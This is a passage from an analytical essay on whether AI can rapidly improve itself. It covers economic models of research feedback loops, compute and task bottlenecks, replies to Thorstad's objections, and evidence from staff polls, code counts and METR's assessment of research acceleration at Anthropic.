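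An efficiency gain lets the developer run the same model with less computing power, so more copies fit on the same chips. The copies are no more capable than before, so the human-level assumption still holds. A capability gain produces a model that can do things the last one couldn't. If AI is already at human level, such gains soon produce a model better than a professional, and the assumption no longer holds.

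Most recent models of the loop describe gains in efficiency. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that they model a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because the copies could at any point work on making AI more intelligent instead, and the fastest path presumably involves some of each. A labour explosion would strengthen arguments that depend on the number of AIs, such as Karnofsky's, but not arguments that depend on an AI that no team of professionals could match.

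Running more copies of an AI is also a poor substitute for having a more capable one. Standard models of research add up researchers' contributions, so enough weak researchers equal a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Copies of a human-level AI would be well above first-year students, but if the next advance needs a researcher of Radford's ability, a billion competent engineers might not find it.

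A developer couldn't easily pursue efficiency gains while avoiding capability gains, because a training method that is twice as efficient can produce the same model with half the computing power or a better model with the same computing power. Developers would therefore have to choose to keep the copies at human level, and a developer with rivals might not do so.

### The model step by step

Chan and colleagues use a formula that economists developed for invention in general. *A* stands for the quality of AI software and *E* for effective research labour, which here means the effective workforce doing AI research. The speed at which *A* rises is

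- d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, doubling the researchers less than doubles the speed, because they get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder good ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every month. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every month, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

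While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies hire. Once copies can do all of it, *E* depends on *A*. Suppose every improvement makes the copies cheaper to run. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of copies on the same chips, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Putting *A* in the place of *E* and adding the exponents gives

- d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1+λ−β)

where *c* is a constant. Dividing by *A* turns this into a percentage growth rate:

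- growth rate = *c* × *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, *A* keeps rising but its growth rate falls.

Chan and colleagues get the same equation for capability gains, but only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency. They call this assumption "potentially questionable". One copy of a better model might do as much research as two copies of the old one, or two hundred, or it might be no better at research.

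Researchers summarise the balance between λ and β in a single number, the returns to research effort, or *r*, but they define it differently. Chan and colleagues write *r* = λ/β, while Ord writes *r* = 1 + λ − β, which is the exponent in the formula for d*A*/d*t*. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is when progress accelerates, but their values can otherwise differ. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, *r* is 2 on Chan and colleagues' definition and 1.25 on Ord's. The published estimates discussed below are of λ/β.

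### A loop that speeds up and a loop that fades

Chan and colleagues averaged estimates from three areas of AI research and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double training efficiency. The next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months, the ninth takes about two weeks, and all nine take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

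If all the gains were in running efficiency, nine doublings would let the developer run 512 times as many copies on the same chips, but the copies would be no smarter. The low estimate of 70,000 copies for a large developer would grow to about 36 million, and the middle estimate of 6 million to about 3 billion.

If the gains were all in training efficiency, the developer could train its next model as though it had 512 times as much computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rises about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold. At that rate, a 512-fold increase would add about 40 points. For comparison, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points. The conversion is rough because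 it assumes that better software helps as much as more chips, but a model 40 points above a human-level one would probably no longer be human-level.

In a less favourable case, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last: 4.5 months, then 5.5, then 6.8.

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.7, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (λ/β) | 1.39 | 0.7 |
| Length of each doubling | 76% of the one before | 123% of the one before |
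| Copies on the same chips after 17 months | 512 times as many | 8 times as many |
| Time for nine doublings | 17 months | 9 years |

Both cases start at today's pace, which leaves out any jump when the copies first arrive. Suppose the copies increase the effective research workforce tenfold at once, and there is enough separate useful work for all of them. With λ at 0.7, progress becomes five times as fast, and the first doubling takes less than a month. Each doubling still takes longer than the last, but the developer could get about eight of them, or roughly 250 times as many copies, in the 17 months before the pace falls back to today's. Whether *r* exceeds 1 determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but a large enough initial jump would matter a lot either way.

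The favourable case also depends on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe of any research team. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1, because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With the same *r* but λ at 1, a tenfold acceleration would need 12 doublings instead of nine and take about 23 months.

Simulations by the research organisation Forethought give a similar range. Its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* concludes that, with computing power held constant, AI progress over a year could easily average more than three times its recent pace and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without a major change in how AI works.

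### Where the estimates of *r* come from

The three estimates that Chan and colleagues averaged come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The estimates essentially compare how fast software improved in the past with how fast the research effort behind it grew. For example, if both grew steadily, with efficiency doubling every nine months and the number of researchers doubling every year, *r* would be about 1.3.

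| What improved | Central estimate of *r* | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Efficiency of AI, with most weight on running costs (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli also lists an older estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. People could cite these estimates to argue either for or against an acceleration.

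His own figure is the most relevant to copies that stay at human level, because running efficiency determines how many of them can run on the chips. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold, so each doubling of research effort has produced slightly more than one doubling of efficiency. But he had to combine efficiency data from as far back as 2012 with staff numbers from late 2022 onwards. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and he calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop accelerates.

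The other estimates use training efficiency, and nobody knows whether running efficiency responds to research in the same way. They may also be too high, because computing power grew enormously over the period and some software improvements pay off only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps relatively little unless developers have a lot of computing power to train with. In a study Tadepalli cites, researchers retrained older designs with and without individual innovations. Out of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, only about 2.6-fold didn't depend on scale. Copies that had to improve software on a fixed stock of chips might find that many of the best ideas needed bigger machines.

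Other errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning and tools, and the possibility that a more able researcher is worth far more than several ordinary ones. Some errors could bias the estimates either way. For example, Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting people who had published in a field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the field borrowed.

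The formula may break down. Economists have tested it on industries that grew by a few percent a year, not on anything that doubles every few weeks. In the favourable case, infinitely many doublings take about 19 months in total, so the formula gives infinitely good software by then. No one expects that, so the formula must stop holding at some point before the 19 months are up.

### Copies don't bring their own chips

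AI researchers have to test their ideas by training and running models, which takes computing power. Copies of a human-level AI would add labour but no chips, and they would leave fewer chips for experiments, because hardware running a copy can't run an experiment at the same time.

How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace compute. A thoughtful researcher may need fewer or smaller experiments to learn the same thing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and labour are probably good substitutes.

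They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), between research labour and compute. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a lack of compute, and if it is below 1, whichever is scarcer limits progress. Their first estimate was 2.58, which suggests that extra labour could accelerate research. But this estimate assumes that a unit of computing power is equally useful every year, and researchers may learn little about large models from experiments on small ones. Their second estimate assumes that research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models, which keep growing. It put σ at −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

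With σ above 1, the loop accelerates if λ exceeds β, as in the formula above. With σ below 1, it accelerates only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that a human team of fixed size would also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Whether the loop accelerates therefore depends on which of their two estimates is closer to the truth, and their data provide little evidence on that. They had 27 observations, one per company per year. They also assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. Epoch AI has since estimated that nine tenths of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Whether this ratio changed matters more than its level, and Whitfill and Wu admit that their second estimate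 could be badly wrong if it changed a lot.

The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across all the checks, but for this question, estimates above and below 1 lead to opposite conclusions.

Even if compute holds research back, it may do so only after a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which labour and compute are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of AI researchers could then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. If σ were 0.5, with labour and compute weighted equally, the same formula would allow only a doubling. Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying there is "no good estimate of this key parameter".

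Ho and Whitfill calculated that if compute counts for about two thirds of research input and the copies add only labour, the returns shrink about threefold. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and the feedback loop would fade. They don't think more arguments will settle the matter and propose experiments instead, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

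Copies might get round the limit by predicting from small experiments what will work at large scale. Researchers can already do this to some extent, and Chan and colleagues think that more research could improve the predictions. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself. It reduces the compute that experiments need, but it also makes the largest training run more powerful, so the gap between them stays the same. A developer could also spend its growing revenue on more chips. This wider loop would be slower because new chip factories and data centres take years to build.

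### The tasks that are left for people

Copies of a human-level AI could in principle do nearly all AI research, but some tasks will probably take longer to automate than others, as choosing research directions has so far. People would have to do those tasks at human speed.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model the whole economy in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, including how AI helps to design chips and earns money that pays for more of them. They find that automating only 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. In their model, automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to that growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods.

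That result depends on a convenient assumption, built into their Cobb-Douglas formula, that the slowest tasks don't hold everything back. With such bottlenecks, they write, more AI workers would add less and less, and growth would trail off. They consider these bottlenecks important, so the 13% shouldn't be taken as a forecast. They show that growth could still explode if AI took over the remaining tasks fast enough.

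In Tadepalli's model of AI research, people leave the tasks that AI can do and concentrate on the rest. Using his central estimate of how well one task can substitute for another, even an unlimited number of AI copies would increase research output only about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks. At 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. The limit rises quickly, but only if AI keeps taking over new tasks, because running more copies can't raise it.

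An acceleration therefore requires both that AI spreads to new tasks quickly enough to keep lifting the limit and that copies become cheaper to run quickly enough to make use of it. Tadepalli assesses the first condition with METR's time horizons, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. Each condition holds at a value of 1 or more. On his central figures, the first holds comfortably at 3.45, while the second, which depends on efficiency, only just holds at 1.07. Both held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges. He warns that the data are too weak to treat this as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

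Tadepalli's result is useful here because his model would count an AI that chose research directions better than any person only as a cheaper worker. The explosion in his model comes from AI doing more of what people already do, at lower cost, which is close to what human-level copies could manage. He also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so his 49% doesn't account for the limit that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure.

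Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two parts, only one of which AI helps to improve. The whole process speeds up until the improved part takes up so little of the total that further work on it hardly matters. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of model. If so, the copies would be better at finding ways to run more copies of themselves than at producing smarter AI.

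They similarly distinguish narrow from broad abilities. AI might become extremely good at the optimisation problems that speed up AI research without improving much at law or medicine, where good data are scarcer and answers cannot be scored automatically. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the Internet will not supply enough text to sustain even the current rate of progress. Developers already get round this shortage in mathematics and programming by training models on problems with checkable answers. It is unclear how far that approach will work in other fields.

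### How long each round takes

The formula for *A* treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately enlarged the workforce. But real AI systems improve in steps. Someone has to find an improvement, build it into a model and put that model to work before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions.

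Ord's main result is that if every round takes at least some minimum time, however short, *A* can't become infinite by any fixed date, because only finitely many rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. In Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about AIs that keep doubling the speed of their own computers, the infinity comes entirely from the rounds getting shorter. Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could make the rounds arbitrarily short.

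A minimum generation time would slow progress well before growth approached infinity. Take the favourable case, where nine doublings take 17 months, and suppose improvements reached the copies only at the end of each three-month round. Each round's progress would then depend on the workforce at its start. After 18 months the developer would have about 18 times as many copies, not 512 times, and it would pass 512 times only after about two and a half years. Progress would still be accelerating, but people would have an extra year to notice and respond.

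The three-month figure has a basis, since the largest training runs can take that long or longer. Other rounds are much shorter. A developer can update a finished model without retraining it from scratch, and a copy can rewrite the tools it uses in seconds. Ord expects these quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same. At the other extreme, developing a replacement for the machines that make the most advanced chips could take decades.

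Ord thinks an explosion might begin with progress growing at the pace that human researchers set. As AI took over, the rounds would shorten and growth would speed up. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle at a new, much faster rate, and eventually level off. He stresses that this doesn't make the loop safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast and never accelerated again, each year would bring a decade of progress.

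He also cautions that a measurement of *r* covers only a short stretch of the relationship between *A* and its rate of increase, while whether growth ever runs away depends on the whole future relationship. An *r* above 1 this year is some evidence for an explosion and an *r* below 1 is some evidence against one, but *r* could change as the easy ideas run out or AI learns new tasks. For the same reason, he wants governments to consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

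### How far this answers Thorstad

Thorstad argued against the singularity hypothesis before most of this work appeared. This strong hypothesis holds that AIs will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, and that this will be a fundamental break in human history. He gives five reasons to doubt the growth in intelligence that this requires.

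Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, which the formula already includes as β. For example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 newly approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problem and not the researcher, so AI researchers will face it too. He is right about that, but progress may not slow as a result. Chips kept improving at a steady rate even as each doubling took more research, because companies kept adding researchers. In the loop, the research itself produces the extra researchers. Whether it produces enough of them depends on *r*, and the estimates of *r* are too uncertain to show whether progress would slow.

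His second objection is that a single bottleneck is enough to slow everything down, and the newer evidence mostly supports him. Experiments, tasks that only people can do and the length of training runs could each be that bottleneck, and no one has shown that any of them isn't. Two METR researchers who worked on Cunningham's paper reviewed a similar list. They didn't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". That possibility is a reason to prepare for an explosion, but it falls well short of the positive case Thorstad asks for.

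Thorstad's third objection concerns physical limits, such as the heat that tightly packed transistors give off. This objection is weaker against a loop that improves only software and runs on existing chips. Software must have limits too, and Chan and colleagues accept that *r* will eventually drop below 1, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. The 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 shows that a 512-fold gain is not absurd, although most of the earlier gain came while computing power was growing.

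He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in players' ratings. Ord's paper contains a partial reply. A chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so when a player's rating rises linearly, their odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Whether progress looks linear or exponential can therefore depend on the scale used to measure it.

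But choosing a different scale doesn't make an AI better at research. Thorstad's objection is still a serious problem for the capability version of the loop, which assumes that research ability rises in proportion to training efficiency. The objection is much weaker against the efficiency version, because doubling running efficiency allows twice as many copies to run, whatever one thinks intelligence is.

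The remaining objection is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Thorstad complains that Chalmers supports sustained growth with one example, Alan Turing, whose ability to design machines led to a large advance. One example from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that growth will continue. There is more evidence now, but it comes from a period when people did the research and computing power was growing, and researchers have to extrapolate from it to a future in which neither is true.

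The studies of *r* offer very little evidence about AIs that exceed people as far as people exceed mice, the kind Chalmers had in mind, because most of the studies measure efficiency. The claim that human-level copies could multiply a few hundredfold in a year or two is much smaller and needs less evidence. Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge".

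He also warns against assuming that fast growth will continue. In 1960 researchers fitted an accelerating curve to world population and found that it would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Even so, it rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Similarly, a loop could follow the favourable case for nine doublings and then stall, and the developer would still have 512 times as many copies as it started with.

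## How much AI speeds up AI research today

The published estimates of *r* come from years when people did nearly all AI research. Evidence about what happens when AI does a growing share of it comes mainly from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data between August and October 2026. Older kinds of evidence, such as employees' estimates of how much faster AI makes them and counts of AI-written code, are easier to collect but weaker, because both could be high at a company whose models were improving no faster than before.

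### What staff say about their own speed

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In March, the median estimate among 130 employees surveyed about an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was four times, The Decoder reports.

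METR gave the October polls very little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's reasons: staff put little effort into their answers, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

METR also knew from its own research how wrong such answers can be. In 2025 it ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

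The trial is out of date because it tested the tools of early 2025. It also left out some of the work where AI might have helped most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant reports holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, along with large, open-ended projects that were hard to describe as a single task. The participant also warned that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

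METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that developers who returned from the first trial finished their tasks about 18% sooner with AI, and new recruits about 4% sooner, but both results were also compatible with no effect. The true gain was probably larger, because many developers now refused to do certain tasks without AI, so the trial missed more of the tasks where AI was most useful. Such trials become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

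In a METR survey published in May 2026, the median respondent thought AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR considers surveys cheap and sometimes useful, but says people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. That month, it also reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the answers gave little evidence about risk because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

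We may learn more from the increase in the estimates, from four to 12 in seven months, than from their level. If staff exaggerated by the same factor each time, AI became three times as helpful. But the questions and respondents may have differed, and people may exaggerate more as they grow more enthusiastic.

### Counting code and tasks

Code output can be measured without relying on people's memories or impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic engineers added eight times as much code per person per day as they did before the company had coding agents. Its leaders estimate that Claude writes more than 90% of all code at the company when scripts and experiments are counted. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

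Thomas Kwa of METR tried to convert the eightfold figure into a research speed-up in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026). Under standard economic assumptions, he found that coding agents alone would make individual researchers more than twice as productive. If AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, they would be between 2.33 and 2.66 times as productive.

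He also gave reasons why the true figure might be lower. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. Researchers may also have AI write code that nobody would have bothered to write before, perhaps sometimes for fun, and that code may be worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

Suppose an engineer who used to add 100 lines of code a day now adds 800. If 200 of these are as useful as the old ones and the other 600 are worth a tenth as much, the day's code is worth 260 of the old lines, so its value has risen 2.6-fold while the line count has risen eightfold. Research also involves much besides code, so the company's research as a whole speeds up by less than that. Kwa notes that Anthropic put its overall research uplift from Mythos "well short of" a doubling, which is consistent with a larger uplift for each researcher.

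Anthropic has since tried to measure research more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that AI leads. Claude led 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This share is more informative than a count of lines of code, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and a model may misjudge how much of a project it led.

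If the 26% is measured by the time the work used to take, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up from automating it to about 1.35 times, even if people now spend no time on that part. Any larger gain has to come from Claude's help with the other 74%, which people still lead.

The estimate has risen rapidly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But six months is a short period to extrapolate from, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over to AI.

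### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, measures how fast the models get better, which staff estimates and code counts do not. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of headcount and compute, and estimates of how efficient training had become. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

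METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On its main estimate, they have since risen 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

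| Data and method | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without its newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

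Readers can't check all of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say only what kind of evidence was missing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

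METR, which saw the hidden evidence, writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Its report is still far better evidence than the polls, because outsiders chose the method and the measure was the models' performance. But its central conclusions rest partly on trust in METR.

Anthropic had reasons to want either a high or a low estimate of the speedup. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear about rapid progress. But it has also promised stricter security and monitoring by the time AI doubles the pace of its progress, a point it said in August it had not reached. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

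### How much of the doubling comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but that METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted so long. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure is redacted.

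The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast, but in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained to work through problems at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company had one speedup of about the same size, so perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reasoning training later.

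METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Earlier evidence also fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress, driven by reasoning models. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's faster pace continued after the 2024 break in its trend, so Anthropic's faster pace lasting a year isn't much evidence that AI research assistants are behind it. METR may have stronger evidence in the redacted pages.

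Tadepalli raises a separate problem in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also need compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have three times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to triple their compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so when both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Applying this share to METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI, and progress would be less than 1.3 times as fast as it would be without AI.

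His argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do, and he has no records of what it did. Taking chips from customers to run extra experiments would lose revenue, and taking them from training would delay the next model. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI arguably deserves some credit for them. But separating AI's contribution from that of the chips still matters for estimating what human-level copies could do, because adding copies would not add chips.

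The two views imply very different effects on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubling and works backwards:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each used to supply half and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.
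2. Software progress depends on researchers and on experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra compute, a threefold gain in software takes nine times as much research labour, and a twofold gain takes four times as much.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required increase is larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported. She means serial acceleration, not ten times as many researchers. She works at METR but did not work on its report or see the redacted evidence.

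If compute for experiments grew in proportion to research labour, as Tadepalli supposes, the same two- to threefold gain in software would take only two to three times as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The staff's figure would then be several times too high. The match between Cotra's estimate and the polls is therefore weak support for either, because it depends on how much compute Anthropic gave its experiments, which METR could not publish.

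A tenfold gain would also be far more than informed observers expected. In April 2026, Redwood Research thought even a fourfold serial acceleration at Anthropic was very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### Clear tasks and messy ones

At Anthropic, METR measured only well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much. METR also found in March 2026 that the people who maintain the software would not have accepted about half of the recent AI-written code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests.

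In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff actually use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. He thinks the gap between the forecasts and actual use is growing every month.

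He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, so his data can't refute a doubling there. But if he is right about the pattern, it matters a great deal for AI research, because researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running and what a confusing result means. Models that improved twice as fast at gradable tasks might speed up those decisions much less.

METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have sped up discovery. These records don't depend on a benchmark or on what staff believe, and no company can redact them. But they have a serious gap for AI research, since companies keep their best algorithms secret. A count of discoveries also gives a minor result as much weight as an important one unless someone grades them.

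A pilot that METR described on 30 November may avoid the problem that spoiled the developer trials, because everyone had the same task and so nobody could hold back one they didn't want to do without AI. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the much older Opus 4.6. Because the pilot compares two AI models, it can show how much more a new model helps than an old one, but not how much AI helps in total.

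### A doubling with people in charge

The policy analyst Dean Ball distinguishes weak recursion, in which AI helps build better AI, from strong recursion, in which AI builds its successor alone. METR found weak recursion at Anthropic, where staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

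The doubling is therefore some evidence that AI research can speed up without strong recursion or an AI that is better than people at everything. Claude still falls short of professionals at some of their ordinary work, and people at Anthropic still direct the research. If AI that needs this supervision already makes progress 1.3 or 1.6 times as fast, copies that matched a capable professional at every part of the job would probably speed it up more, because they could also do the reading, deciding and explaining that now have to wait for a person.

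How much more human-level AI would speed up research depends on why progress has sped up. If Cotra is right, research labour has been a powerful input even without extra experiments, and millions of human-level copies could have a very large effect. If Tadepalli is right, much of the speedup came from chips. If nostalgebraist is right, little of it came from AI's help, so the doubling is almost no evidence of what human-level copies would do.

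Anthropic's experience isn't a clean test of the human-level assumption either, because Claude writes much faster than people can think and is better than nearly all of them at mathematics. Some of the research speed-up may come from abilities other than speed that a copy limited to professional level would lack.

A constant twofold speedup is also different from a loop in which progress keeps accelerating. METR saw no clear obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment and isn't confident. Whether the pace will keep rising is still an open question. Even if it stays at double the old rate, AI would spend less time at roughly human level. Progress beyond that level that would have taken two years at Anthropic's old pace would take about one, so governments and companies would have about half as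 long to prepare for systems that no professional could match.

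## Which arguments need rapid self-improvement

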